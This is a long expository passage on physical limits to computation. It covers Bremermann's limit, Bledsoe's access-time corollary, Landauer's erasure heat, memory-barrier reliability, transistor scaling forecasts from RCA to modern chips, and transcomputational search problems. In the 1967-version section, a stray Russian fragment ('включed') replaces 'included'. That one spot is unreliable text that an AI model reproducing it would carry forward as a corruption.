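The Earth-sized computer would have to be massively parallel. A signal would take at least 0.04 second to cross the planet, so two processors on opposite sides could exchange a question and answer only about a dozen times per second. The total is the sum of the bits that all the parts process locally, whether or not they are working on the same problem.

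### Bremermann's own reservations

Bremermann called 2 × 10^47 a generous estimate. It applies to a self-contained system, so for a computer that runs on mains electricity, the mass in the formula has to include whatever powers it. Some of the mass must also go into the apparatus that measures the markers. If that apparatus takes up half the mass, the limit on the rest falls by half.

He also had a reservation about accuracy. He defined ΔE as the mean deviation of the energy from its expected value, so two levels only ΔE apart overlap considerably, and the receiver sometimes mistakes one for the other. Digital computing needs very high accuracy, and he expected that achieving it would require redundancy, which would lower the useful rate, but he did not estimate by how much. If the measured energies follow a bell curve, a receiver choosing between two levels ΔE apart is wrong about 34 percent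 of the time. By Shannon's theory, a binary channel with that error rate delivers only about 0.07 bit of reliable information per use, even with the best possible coding. The limit for accurate processing with such markers would then be about 10^46 bits per second per gram, roughly one power of ten below the original limit of about 10^47.

These corrections all lower the limit, so it still holds as an upper bound. A flaw in the argument itself would be more serious. Bremermann acknowledged that possibility and called his result a conjecture because, he wrote, the argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem."

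### The check against Shannon's formula

Under the heading "Criticism", Bremermann compared his result with Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. A channel that can carry frequencies up to ν_max, with signal power S and noise power N, can transmit

ν_max · log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second

with as few errors as the sender wishes. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 4,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 40,000 bits per second.

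Bremermann set the highest possible frequency for a computer of mass m at mc²/h, because a quantum of any higher frequency would need more energy than the whole machine contains. Shannon's formula then gives a capacity of (mc²/h) · log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the logarithm is one and the capacity is mc²/h.

*Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, by Bekenstein and Schiffer, gives a rough explanation of Shannon's formula that helps show why the signal-to-noise ratio should be one. Noise blurs the strength of a signal, so a receiver can distinguish only about (S + N)/N levels, and the logarithm of that number is the information in one reading. Bremermann had counted the levels of his markers in the same way, with ΔE in place of the noise. A ratio of one gives two levels, empty or one step up, which is the arrangement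 he had already found to be best. The two calculations are nearly the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Bremermann had to specify the source of the noise. His derivation had left out thermal noise, and Shannon's capacity grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, so something other than heat had to keep the noise term N above zero. He interpreted N as quantum noise, the fluctuations that quantum theory predicts in whatever quantity carries the signal, even in a perfectly cold channel. The limit depends only weakly on the signal-to-noise ratio. A signal a thousand times stronger than the noise would raise the limit tenfold, and a ratio of 10^30 would raise it a hundredfold.

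Communication engineers were working on quantum noise at the same time. Gordon (1962), in *Quantum Effects in Communications Systems*, calculated how much information various receivers, including amplifiers and devices that count individual quanta, could extract from an electromagnetic wave. In his analysis, quantum effects become unimportant when the signal or noise power is large compared with hνB, where ν is the channel's central frequency and B its bandwidth. Bekenstein and Schiffer point out that Gordon had also combined Shannon's formula with the uncertainty relation. Bremermann's new result was a limit proportional to the energy alone, regardless of how the channel was built.

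### Bledsoe's shortest memory access

W. W. Bledsoe, a researcher in Palo Alto who also worked on artificial evolution, heard about the conjecture in November 1960 and immediately saw that it had a consequence for computer memories. He published this corollary as a one-page note, *A Basic Limitation on the Speed of Digital Computers* (Bledsoe, 1961), so it appeared in print before the conjecture it depends on.

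The access time of a memory, ΔT, is the time it takes to measure a stored item and carry it to the place where the machine will use it. In Bremermann's account, Bledsoe's argument goes as follows. Let b be the limit of 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. In a time ΔT, a gram of memory can deliver at most b · ΔT bits. If the material has a density of d grams per cubic centimetre, a memory of volume V can therefore hold at most

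V · d · b · ΔT bits

and still deliver any of them within the access time.

Information also takes time to travel through the machine. The average path in a computer of volume V is about (V/4)^(1/3) long. For a one-litre machine this is 6.3 centimetres, which light crosses in 0.2 nanoseconds. Slower measurements reduce the travel time, because each gram can hold more bits and the machine can be smaller. Bledsoe took the best compromise to be a machine that spends about equal time measuring information and moving it, so that (V/4)^(1/3) ≈ c · ΔT, or V ≈ 4c³ · ΔT³.

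Finally, he assumed that the smallest conceivable machine has two bits. Putting this together gives

4 · d · c³ · b · ΔT⁴ ≥ 2.

With a density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre, ΔT is 8 × 10^-21 second, which Bremermann gave as 10^-20. He called the density the only assumption apart from the conjecture, and wrote that no material on Earth exceeds 20, although platinum and osmium are slightly denser. ΔT depends on the fourth root of the density, so using osmium shortens it by only 3 percent. For the same reason, an error of a factor of 10,000 in Bremermann's limit would change Bledsoe's by only a factor of ten.

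A more serious difficulty is that the two-bit machine would be a cube about 4 × 10^-12 metre across, some 25 times narrower than an atom, with little more mass than a single electron. The density of gold or osmium is an average over many atoms and does not apply inside one. Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, which has a density of about 2 × 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre. With that density the formula gives about 5 × 10^-24 second. So 10^-20 second is a fair bound for machines made of ordinary solid material, but the argument doesn't establish it for every possible arrangement of matter.

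The minimum access time of a memory again grows as a fourth root, here of the number of bits. For a trillion bits the formula gives 7 × 10^-18 second. This is far shorter than is realistic, since the memory would have to fit into a cube three nanometres across, with about 500 million bits per atom.

Bledsoe's result limits serial machines, which carry out one step at a time and often need the result of one step before they can begin the next. Bremermann's example was the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes a single symbol per step. If every step needs at least one memory access, such a machine can take at most about 10^20 steps per second, whatever its mass. A parallel machine has many accesses under way at once, so its total rate still grows with its mass even if each access takes 10^-20 second or longer. One gram would need 2 × 10^27 one-bit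 accesses in progress at every moment to reach 2 × 10^47 bits per second, if each access took 10^-20 second.

*Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) reaches a limit for serial processors without assuming anything about density. A processor cannot finish a step before light has crossed it, so a serial machine can work at the full rate mc²/h only if it is smaller than h/mc. For one gram this is 2 × 10^-39 metre. According to general relativity, a gram of matter would collapse into a black hole long before anyone could compress it that far. With gravity taken into account, the highest serial rate for any mass is

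(c⁵/Gh)^(1/2) ≈ 10^43 bits per second,

where G is the gravitational constant. Only a machine of about 5 × 10^-5 gram could reach this rate. A heavier machine is larger even at the smallest size that gravity permits, so light takes longer to cross it. For one gram the highest serial rate is about 10^38 bits per second, roughly a billionth of Bremermann's limit.

### Why fast signals cost more energy

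The speed limit is about how much energy a machine contains. The last part of Bremermann's argument is about how much of it turns into heat. He started from an analysis by the physicist Léon Brillouin of a harmonic oscillator, a system that can hold energy only in equal steps of hν, as a light wave of a single frequency does. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the oscillator's energy is above a certain value. If the surroundings have temperature T, Brillouin found that the answer costs at least

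- kT ln 2 of energy when hν is smaller than kT,
- hν when hν is larger than kT.

At low frequencies, random thermal motion determines the energy needed per bit, regardless of frequency. At high frequencies, a single quantum has more energy than the thermal motion, and the energy needed per bit rises in proportion to the frequency. Bremermann admitted that an oscillator was a very special case, but he expected the result to hold more generally, partly because Landauer had found a minimum of about kT per bit for a quite different system.

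Quantum noise overtakes thermal noise at a frequency of kT/h. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-14 erg, and dividing by Planck's constant gives 6 × 10^12 cycles per second. Bremermann printed 4 × 10^12 because he multiplied by 10^26 instead of 1/h, which is 1.5 × 10^26. His figure happens to be close to 4.3 × 10^12, the frequency at which hν equals kT ln 2. At 1 kelvin the changeover is at 2 × 10^10 cycles per second. He thought that computers built from cryotrons, superconducting switches that work only at very low temperatures, might one day switch in 10^-10 second and so reach the region where quantum noise is greater.

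Bremermann advised designers to keep the machine cold, avoid high frequencies, and get speed from many slow channels instead of a few fast ones. Suppose a machine at room temperature has to send 10^15 bits per second, and each channel carries one bit per cycle. Two channels of orange light would be enough, but they would need at least 0.33 milliwatt. A set of 160 channels at 6 × 10^12 cycles per second could carry the same traffic with about 4 microwatts, an 80th of the power.

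Later theory supports this advice. In 1983, the physicist John Pendry used thermodynamics to show that the maximum bit rate of a single noiseless channel grows only with the square root of the power. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review that still lists Bremermann's limit among the basic limits on information, puts Pendry's minimum power for a billion bits per second at about 10^-16 watt. Sending ten billion bits per second would take a hundred times as much power through one channel, but only ten times as much if divided equally among ten.

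Bremermann did not apply the minimum heat of erasure, kT ln 2 per bit, to his own Earth-sized computer. At room temperature, the energy in its entire mass would be enough to erase only about 2 × 10^62 bits, 31 powers of ten short of 10^93. Cooling it to 1 kelvin would increase that number only by a factor of 300. The figure of 10^93 can still stand as an upper bound, because a machine that erases nothing could in principle avoid producing this heat, but the bound is extremely loose for any machine that erases most of what it processes.

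### The 1967 version

Bremermann returned to the subject at a symposium that met in Berkeley in the summer of 1965 and again that winter. His paper, *Quantum noise and information*, appeared in the biology and health volume of the *Proceedings of the Fifth Berkeley Symposium on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1967). In it he argued that three physical barriers limit every computer. The light barrier is the maximum speed of signals, the quantum barrier is the limit that energy places on the rate of processing, and the thermodynamic barrier is the heat that processing generates. The 1962 paper had включed all three, but light came in only through Bledsoe's corollary and heat through a separate discussion of efficiency, whereas the 1967 paper treated them together. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the later theorems, likewise describes the rate of processing as subject to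 all three.

Bremermann also changed how he derived the quantum limit. In 1962 he had counted how many energy levels a receiver could tell apart in a given time, and used Shannon's formula only as a check. The later version derives the limit from Shannon's formula. A signal must contain at least one quantum, and a quantum of frequency ν has energy hν, which cannot exceed the system's total energy E. No frequency in the signal can therefore exceed E/h, and Bremermann used this maximum as the bandwidth in Shannon's formula. *Quantum speed limits* calls the procedure "almost heuristic".

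The new argument also implies a minimum mass. A quantum with a frequency of one cycle per second has an energy equivalent to 7.4 × 10^-48 gram, so a machine needs at least about that much mass for every bit per second it processes. A machine that processes 10^15 bits per second needs at least roughly a hundred-thousandth of the mass of an electron.

That leaves the signal-to-noise ratio, which Bremermann had simply set to one in 1962. In his later papers he tried to derive it from the uncertainty relation, by identifying Shannon's noise with the unavoidable spread in the energy of a signal that lasts for a limited time. Bekenstein and Schiffer, who found this step obscure, give his final result as

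(E/h) · log₂(1 + 4π) bits per second.

The 4π probably comes from dividing the energy of one quantum, h/τ for a signal of duration τ, by h/(4πτ), the smallest energy spread that the usual textbook uncertainty relation allows. The logarithm is about 3.8, so the limit for one gram rises from 1.36 × 10^47 to 5.1 × 10^47 bits per second. Critics objected that Shannon's formula belongs to classical physics and cannot yield a quantum limit. Bekenstein and Schiffer agreed that the derivation was weak, but they counted the quantum states available to a signal with a fixed maximum energy and arrived at a limit of E/h, the same ratio that Bremermann had published in 1962.

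## The smallest component that works reliably, from 1960 to today's chips

Bremermann's limit depends only on how much energy a machine contains, so it sets no minimum size for a component. But a component must hold its state until the machine uses it, and small components do this less reliably. Heat can switch them from one state to another, and quantum effects give them a small chance of switching even without an outside disturbance.

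Between 1960 and 1962, researchers at IBM and RCA estimated how small a component could be and still work reliably. IBM's researchers put the limit at about a hundred atoms or electron spins. RCA's put it at a cube ten micrometres on a side, but the gates in today's transistors are hundreds of times shorter.

### A bit behind a barrier

A component that stores one bit can be modelled as a particle that rests in either of two hollows with a hill between them. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right for 1. The particle might be an electron on one side or the other of an insulating layer. In a magnetic memory, the particle's position corresponds to the direction in which a small magnet points, and the hill is the energy needed to reverse the magnet.

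Random thermal motion shakes the particle about ν times a second, and each time there is a small chance that it gets enough energy to clear the hill. If the hill has height V, the particle escapes at a rate of about

ν · e^(−V/kT) per second,

where kT measures thermal energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 0.026 electronvolt. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.)

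The particle can also tunnel, which means that it appears on the far side without ever having had the energy to go over the top. For a barrier of width w and a particle of mass m, this happens at a rate of about

ν · e^(−2w√(2mV)/ħ) per second.

Cooling the device slows the thermal escapes but leaves the tunnelling rate unchanged.

Suppose a memory has to keep 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte, for ten years (3.2 × 10^8 seconds) with about one loss. If ν is 10^12 per second, the particles make about 3 × 10^30 attempts to cross the barrier, and only one may succeed. The natural logarithm of 3 × 10^30 is about 70, so the barrier has to be 70 kT high, which is 1.8 electronvolts at 300 kelvin. The exponent for tunnelling also has to reach 70. For an electron behind a 1.8-electronvolt barrier, this means the barrier must be about 5 nanometres wide, or some twenty silicon atoms.

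The loss rates depend exponentially on the barrier's height and width, so a slightly larger barrier stores the bits for much longer. Storing them a thousand times as long takes a barrier 77 kT high instead of 70, and 5.3 nanometres wide instead of 5.1. But if the barrier is 10 percent too low, the memory loses about 1,100 bits instead of one. If the barrier is right but the memory runs at 350 kelvin, it loses about 23,000.

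The width a barrier needs also depends on the particle's mass. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so to block a proton, a barrier of the same height would need to be only 0.12 nanometre wide, about the size of a hydrogen atom. Tunnelling is therefore mainly a problem for devices that store or block electrons.

### How finely to divide a pound of magnet

*Physical versus Logical Coupling in Memory Systems* (1960) examines how finely a designer should divide a fixed amount of memory material. John Swanson of IBM, who wrote it, had died by then, and his colleague Landauer put the manuscript into its final form. A pound of magnetic material could make one bit that would practically never flip, or an enormous number of bits so small that they would lose their contents almost at once. Both memories are nearly useless, so the capacity must be highest somewhere in between.

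A larger cell is more reliable because its parts hold one another in place. If n units lock together, the cell flips only when all n flip at the same time. Swanson assumed that the lock takes a time τ to act and that a single unit on its own would flip γ times a second. The chance that all n flip within the same interval τ is then (γτ)^n, so each extra unit reduces the failure rate by the same factor. The barrier formulas give the same rule, because the locked units behave like one particle n times as heavy behind a barrier n times as high, and both exponents grow in proportion to n.

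Swanson called this physical coupling. The alternative, which he called logical coupling, is redundancy: the designer leaves the cells small and unreliable and protects the data with an error-correcting code. To compare the two, he assumed the best possible code and ignored the equipment for encoding and decoding. If a cell of volume v has probability q of having flipped by the time the machine reads it, Shannon's theory gives a capacity per unit of volume of

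(1/v) · [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)].

Smaller cells make 1/v larger but bring q closer to one half, where the bracket is zero. For a long storage time t, Swanson found that the best cell has a barrier of approximately

ln(νt) + ln ln(νt),

measured in units of kT. He considered storage times from a second to a thousand years and got barriers between about 14 and 44 kT. Real codes fall short of the ideal, so he allowed for larger barriers, but he thought 100 kT was the most anyone was likely to need.

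The barrier determines the size of the cell. Each participating unit, such as an electron spin in a magnet, typically adds about kT to the barrier, so the best cell has at most about a hundred units and is a cube with about five of them on a side. Swanson pointed out that a piece this small would probably stop being magnetic, since magnetism needs a minimum number of spins acting together. Reaching such a cell to read or write it would also be extremely difficult. The only storage he knew of that came close was genetic material, and he thought the tradeoff for its compactness was a reading time of about one gestation period. He speculated that heat and tunnelling might contribute to mutations.

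Redundancy gains little in this setting. For the ten-year memory above, Swanson's formula puts the best cell at a barrier of about 53 kT. Each cell then has a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong after ten years, and with a perfect code the memory would hold about 29 percent more than uncoded 70-kT cells made from the same material. Landauer made the same point in a note in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), writing that a designer who makes each cell slightly larger than Swanson's optimum can do without the code. He added that the figure of a hundred units came from the small energy each unit contributes in ordinary memory materials. A single particle can hold a bit at room temperature if its barrier is several electronvolts high.

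Von Neumann's multiplexed computer needed 14,000 wires for each original one, whereas a magnet gets its reliability from a hundred naturally coupled spins. However, this coupling protects much less against crosstalk, the disturbance to a cell when the machine operates on its neighbours. The disturbance is nearly the same throughout a small cell, so all its parts tend to flip together.

In *A survey of some physical limitations on computer elements*, Freiser and Marcus (1969) discussed crosstalk as one of the main difficulties with single-particle memories. (This was Paul Marcus of IBM, not the S. M. Marcus who worked with Wallmark at RCA.) They also considered speed, which differs between rearranging electrons, turning spins and moving atomic nuclei because the inertia is different. Landauer (1970), in *The Future Evolution of the Computer*, reported their conclusion that devices relying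 on the relaxation of electron spins could not switch as fast as the best experimental transistors of the day. Freiser and Marcus saw no objection in principle to extremely dense storage, since atoms are so small, and gave the genetic code and the mammalian brain as examples.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Swanson's calculation dealt with a bit that the machine leaves unchanged. In his 1961 paper, Landauer used the same picture of two hollows and a hill to study what happens when the machine changes the bit. His main example was the operation "restore to one", which must put the particle in the right-hand hollow, whichever hollow it started in.

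Moving the particle to 1 takes no net energy if its starting position is known. A particle already at 1 can stay there. A particle at 0 needs a push to get over the hill, but the machine can brake it on the way down and recover the energy. But computers apply the same operation whatever the data, so a single sequence of forces has to bring the particle to 1 whether it starts at 0 or 1.

Without friction, no such sequence exists. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so the reversed operation would have to take a particle at rest in the right-hand hollow to two different places, but the laws allow only one. With friction, a strong, slow push to the right brings the particle to the same place from either start, and the surplus energy becomes heat.

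Landauer derived the minimum heat released by resetting a bit by counting states. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible physical states as a bit that is certainly 1. Resetting it to 1 halves that number and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. If the data have a known pattern, the minimum is lower, and it is zero when every bit is already 1. To reach this lower minimum, the designer has to tailor the reset to the pattern.

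The same counting applies to any operation whose output does not determine its input. Landauer's example was a tiny machine with three bits. In one cycle it takes eight equally likely states to only four, two of them with probability 1/8 and the other two with probability 3/8. This loses 1.19 bits of information, so each cycle must release at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer printed 1.18 kT, apparently because he left out the factor ln 2.)

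He thought the heat also had a useful function. In a computer that von Neumann had designed from oscillators, each oscillator takes up the majority signal of three others. When all three agree, the combined signal is three times as strong as when they split two to one. Energy losses in the circuit bring the signal back to standard strength before the next step, much as a restoring stage does in von Neumann's multiplexing. Without these losses, a signal's strength would depend more and more on its history, and the machine might stop working after several cycles.

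A fast machine releases far more than the minimum. Landauer analysed a bit that the machine switches by lowering one hollow relative to the other while leaving a hill between them. If each switch turns an energy of 2Δ into heat, the bit can switch at most

cosh(Δ/kT)

times before thermal motion destroys the stored information. To switch 10^15 times, it has to release about 70 kT each time, a hundred times the minimum for erasure. This relation is specific to the model. A bit that has no hill, and keeps its state only because it drifts slowly, needs vastly more energy for the same number of switches.

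Landauer also asked whether a computer could avoid erasing anything. Each step of a calculation can be made reversible if the machine keeps some extra output, but then the memory fills with intermediate results. Each step also needs a fresh zero to write on, and setting those zeros before the program starts is itself an erasure. He concluded that a reversible machine would only move the heat from running the program to loading it.

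Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way round this in 1973. His machine records every step in spare memory, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards. Each backward step undoes an earlier one, so the spare memory returns to zeros without anything being erased, and the machine is left with its input and the answer. This takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation and enough memory to hold the record. Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing information, and logic itself has no minimum heat. The argument assumes that the machine makes no errors, since a noisy machine has to erase information.

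Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. They used laser light to create two hollows for the bead, then erased its position by lowering the barrier between them and pushing the bead to one side. The slower they did this, the less heat they measured, and the average approached kT ln 2. Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise test in 2014. As a control, they manipulated a bead in a similar way without reducing the number of possible states, and this needed no net work when done slowly. In both experiments a single run could release less heat than the limit, which applies to the average. The experiments used single beads and slow operations, so they confirm the minimum but don't show how close a fast computer could come to it.

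Landauer estimated that computers in 1970 used about 10^10 times as much energy per logic step as the limit, and he called the fundamental limits useless as a guide to the engineer.

### RCA's ten-micrometre limit

At RCA, J. Torkel Wallmark and S. M. Marcus started from transistors as manufacturers made them and looked for everything that could make a small one fail, in the factory or during use.

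One cause was the random position of dopants, the foreign atoms that manufacturers add to a semiconductor to control how it conducts. A region that should contain n dopants typically has about √n too many or too few. This variation is 0.1 percent for a million dopants but 10 percent for a hundred, so very small transistors made to the same design would behave differently. The tools for dividing up the semiconductor also had limited precision.

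The number of charge carriers in a device fluctuates during use, and densely packed devices get hot. Cosmic rays can free enough charge to cause a temporary error, or knock atoms out of place and damage the device permanently.

Wallmark and Marcus applied all this to their computer of 100,000 components with one failure a month. They found that, under reasonable conditions, the smallest usable device was a cube about 10 micrometres on a side. *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, a conference abstract from the previous year (Wallmark and Marcus, 1961), gives the equivalent density as 10^10 components per cubic inch. The active regions of many existing devices were only two to five times larger than the minimum. They wrote that, as far as the devices themselves were concerned, "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached."

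The 1962 paper was a little more cautious. It put the limit at a "not too distant" point and recommended redundancy, negative feedback and self-organizing systems as ways to continue. RF Cafe's *Microelectronics January 1963 Electronics World* describes a magazine chart of the time that showed a limit of 10^13 nonredundant semiconductor devices per cubic foot, 20 times the density it gave for neurons in the brain, 5 × 10^11 per cubic foot.

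### Why the forecast failed

Ten years later, in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) calculated a minimum size of a few tenths of a micrometre for the MOS transistor, which has since become the standard component of computer chips. In this transistor, current flows through a channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, lies above the channel on a thin layer of oxide, and its voltage turns the current on and off.

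The source and the drain are each surrounded by a depletion region, a zone with hardly any mobile charge. If the two regions touch, current flows whatever the gate voltage is, a fault that engineers call punch-through. The channel therefore has to be at least as long as two depletion regions. Each of them has a thickness of

√(2ε(V + φ) / qC),

where V is the drain voltage, φ is a voltage built into the junction, C is the concentration of dopants, q is the charge of an electron and ε describes how silicon responds to an electric field. A designer can make the channel shorter by lowering the voltage or by adding dopants. With more dopants, however, the gate needs a stronger field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the oxide. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half the field at which this becomes a danger.

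For a supply of 2 volts, they got an oxide 14 nanometres thick and channel lengths of 0.24 and 0.41 micrometre for the two transistors of an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. The smallest channels in production were about ten times longer. The lowest voltage they considered practical for a minimum-size device was 0.7 volt, which gives an oxide 5 nanometres thick and a channel 0.15 micrometre long. They expected a thinner oxide to leak too much, because electrons would tunnel through it.

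Random variation in the dopants was tolerable even at 0.15 micrometre. At that size, a cube with sides half the channel length contains about 170 dopant atoms. Hoeneisen and Mead wanted an 80 percent chance that none of the million transistors on a chip would deviate by more than 40 percent. The typical variation for 170 atoms is 13, or 8 percent. A deviation five times as large, or 40 percent, happens about twice in ten million cases, so a chip with a million transistors just meets the requirement. They concluded that this limit was important but less severe than the one set by the strength of the oxide.

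Heat depended heavily on the type of circuit. At 2 volts and 10 megahertz, inverters in which one transistor conducts all the time would release 2,000 watts per square centimetre if packed as tightly as possible. Inverters whose two transistors never conduct together use energy only when they switch, and would release 0.71 watt per square centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead therefore expected up to 30 million transistors per square centimetre, running at 10 to 30 megahertz.

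Heat remained a concern as transistors shrank. By 1970, Robert Keyes of IBM had calculated that logic circuits could become about ten times faster than the best laboratory examples before the transistors were too small to pass their heat to the surrounding crystal. *Physical limits in digital electronics* (Keyes, 1975), a longer analysis, again treated heat removal as a limit on miniaturization, alongside the quantum and thermal limits on storing information. Heat eventually stopped the rise in clock speeds, as Intel's experience in 2004 showed, but transistors continued to get smaller.

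Wallmark later lowered his estimate to about 100 nanometres, a hundredth of the length he and Marcus had given. In *A statistical model for determining the minimum size in integrated circuits* (Wallmark, 1979), he started from the smallest spot that a beam of light, electrons or ions could draw. He put this at 2.5 nanometres, partly because of the uncertainty principle and the size of the molecules in the light-sensitive coating. Measuring a distance means locating both of its ends, and after allowing for that he got a smallest resolvable distance of about 10 nanometres.

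For a whole circuit pattern, many such measurements must all succeed. Wallmark assumed 100,000 measurements and accepted a yield of 37 percent, which is the yield when chips average one fatal fault each. The minimum line width was then 70 nanometres if all the measurements were independent, and 30 nanometres if the pattern was perfectly repetitive. Dopants, cosmic rays and natural radioactivity raised the minimum to about 100 nanometres for silicon transistors.

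Manufacturers have passed this limit as well. Gulyaev, Sandomirskii and colleagues (1984), in *Physical limitations on miniaturization in microelectronics*, distinguish limits set by the manufacturing process from limits set by how a device operates. Engineers moved the manufacturing limits with better tools and the operating limits by changing the device. Hoeneisen and Mead had said that their results applied only to flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide, for which they put the shortest conceivable channel at 20 nanometres, even with no voltage applied. Since 2011, manufacturers have built transistors in which the gate surrounds a thin fin or sheet of silicon on several sides. This gives the gate much better control of the channel, which then needs few dopants or none. That reduces both the problem of random dopants and the need for a strong field.

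Engineers also accepted leakage that the earlier authors had ruled out. By the early 2000s, gate oxides in processors were just over a nanometre thick, a quarter of Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum. A logic gate holds its state for only a fraction of a nanosecond before the circuit sets it again, so electrons that tunnel through the oxide waste power but rarely cause an error. When the waste became too great, Intel switched in 2007 to a hafnium-based insulator, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control.

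The biggest change was in reliability. One failure per component every 8,300 years was enough for the computer Wallmark and Marcus envisioned. Nvidia's B200 processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. At the 1962 failure rate, a chip with 10^11 transistors would fail every 2.6 seconds on average. For the chip to run for an average of a month without redundancy, each transistor would need a mean time between failures of 8.3 billion years.

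Part of that improvement came from cleaner manufacturing, and part from designing chips to tolerate faulty components. Memory chips have spare rows to replace faulty ones, and many use error-correcting codes that can repair a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. This use of redundancy is consistent with Wallmark and Marcus's paper, which had "nonredundant" in its title and named redundancy as a remedy. Their mistake was to treat the failure rates and materials of 1961 as though they were nearly as fixed as the laws of physics.

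### The 1.5-nanometre switch

In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues looked for a limit that did not depend on materials or manufacturing. They asked how small and fast switches could be, using the least possible energy, in any machine that represents bits with electrons and energy barriers and erases information as it computes.

The least energy is Landauer's kT ln 2, or 0.018 electronvolt at 300 kelvin. An electron with energy E has momentum √(2mE). The uncertainty relation for position and momentum then implies that no device can confine it to a space much smaller than

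ħ / √(2m · kT ln 2) ≈ 1.5 nanometres.

The energy-time relation gives a matching switching time of ħ/(kT ln 2), about 0.04 picosecond. A square centimetre would hold 4.7 × 10^13 switches of this size, packed edge to edge. If all of them switched at full speed and lost their energy every time, they would release 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, nearly 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun. Under these assumptions, a chip would melt long before it reached the size limit.

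The 1.5-nanometre switch is also far too unreliable to use. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance that heat carries the electron over it is e^(−ln 2), or one half, at each attempt. A higher barrier makes thermal escapes rarer and slows tunnelling through a given width, but the allowed rate of tunnelling has to fall too. If both exponents have to equal some number L, the barrier needs a width of about

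0.61 · √L nanometres

for an electron at 300 kelvin. With L = 70, this is the 5 nanometres of the ten-year memory. An L of 30 would mean one failure in 10^13 attempts and a width of 3.3 nanometres. So a useful barrier for electrons has to be two to three times as wide as the minimum switch.

Craig Lent, Mo Liu and Yuhui Lu challenged the heat estimate in 2006. They simulated circuits of molecular cells in which a clock signal slowly raises and lowers the barriers, so that charge moves without a sudden drop in energy. In the simulations, the cells had to release about kT of heat only when the circuit erased a bit. A circuit that held its intermediate results and then cleared them in reverse order, as in Bennett's scheme, could release much less. A high barrier makes a bit reliable, but a machine doesn't have to release the barrier's full energy as heat every time it switches. They did not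 challenge the size limit for electrons, and their circuits existed only as simulations.

The size limit depends on the effective mass of electrons, which is the mass they appear to have when they respond to forces inside a crystal. This mass is larger in some materials than in silicon. Sujay Desai, Ali Javey and colleagues at Berkeley used this in 2016 to build a transistor from molybdenum disulfide, with a carbon nanotube one nanometre across as its gate. It switched properly, although the gate was narrower than Zhirnov's minimum. However, their simulations showed that when the transistor was off, the barrier blocking the current was about 3.9 nanometres long, nearly four times the width of the gate.

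Commercial transistors are still several times larger. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of what it calls a 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, but the name no longer refers to any dimension of the device. For this generation, the 2021 edition of the IEEE's semiconductor roadmap projected gates 45 nanometres apart and wires 20 nanometres apart, centre to centre. The gates themselves are somewhat more than 10 nanometres long, about a seven-hundredth of the 10 micrometres that Wallmark and Marcus gave.

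Flash memory is the closest commercial counterpart of the worked example. It stores electrons behind an insulating oxide barrier and has to keep them there for about ten years without power, so its designers have had much less room to shrink the barrier than designers of logic. The oxide has stayed roughly 6 to 8 nanometres thick, although the cells around it have become far smaller.

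## What the limit was taken to show about intelligence

Around 1960, programs that played chess, proved theorems or recognized patterns often worked by trying one possibility after another, and the number of possibilities grew much faster than the size of the problem. Bremermann used his limit to argue that for many problems no computer would ever be fast enough to try every possibility, because doing so would take more processing than matter can deliver.

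### Too many possibilities to try

Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, according to a figure that Bremermann took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. (Shannon had calculated this number in 1950 by allowing 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, over 40 pairs.) A grid of 100 × 100 cells, each black or white, can show 2^10,000 patterns, or about 10^3000, even though its picture is much coarser than a television's. An Earth-sized computer running since the planet formed could process only about 10^93 bits, so it could not examine every game or every pattern.

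Bremermann gave the same argument for finding the best setting of n on-off variables. Thirty variables have about a billion settings, but 300 have about 2 × 10^90, which he considered out of reach. At one bit per setting, the search would use only 1/500 of the 10^93-bit limit. If the machine had to read all 300 variables for each setting, it would process 6 × 10^92 bits, or 60% of the limit.

In 1977 he called problems that need more than about 10^93 bits "transcomputational". The standard example is a chip with 309 on-off inputs and one output. It has 2^309, or about 10^93, input combinations, so nobody can test them all. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) reproduces a list of similar cases, such as 194 variables with three states each or 93 variables with ten. An 18 × 18 grid of black or white cells also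 has more than 10^93 possible patterns.

Bremermann wrote that researchers would have to look for "quality, for refinements, for tricks", but he did not conclude that machines would fail at these tasks. He expected a theory of heuristics, methods for eliminating unpromising possibilities. He also wrote that faster computers would be a great help, but that as far as problems in principle were concerned, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be."

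### Ashby's limit on selection

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew much wider conclusions. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) he had treated intelligence as the power to select appropriately, as a chess player selects one move from many. *What is an intelligent machine?* adds that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. On this definition, a limit on processing information also limits intelligence.

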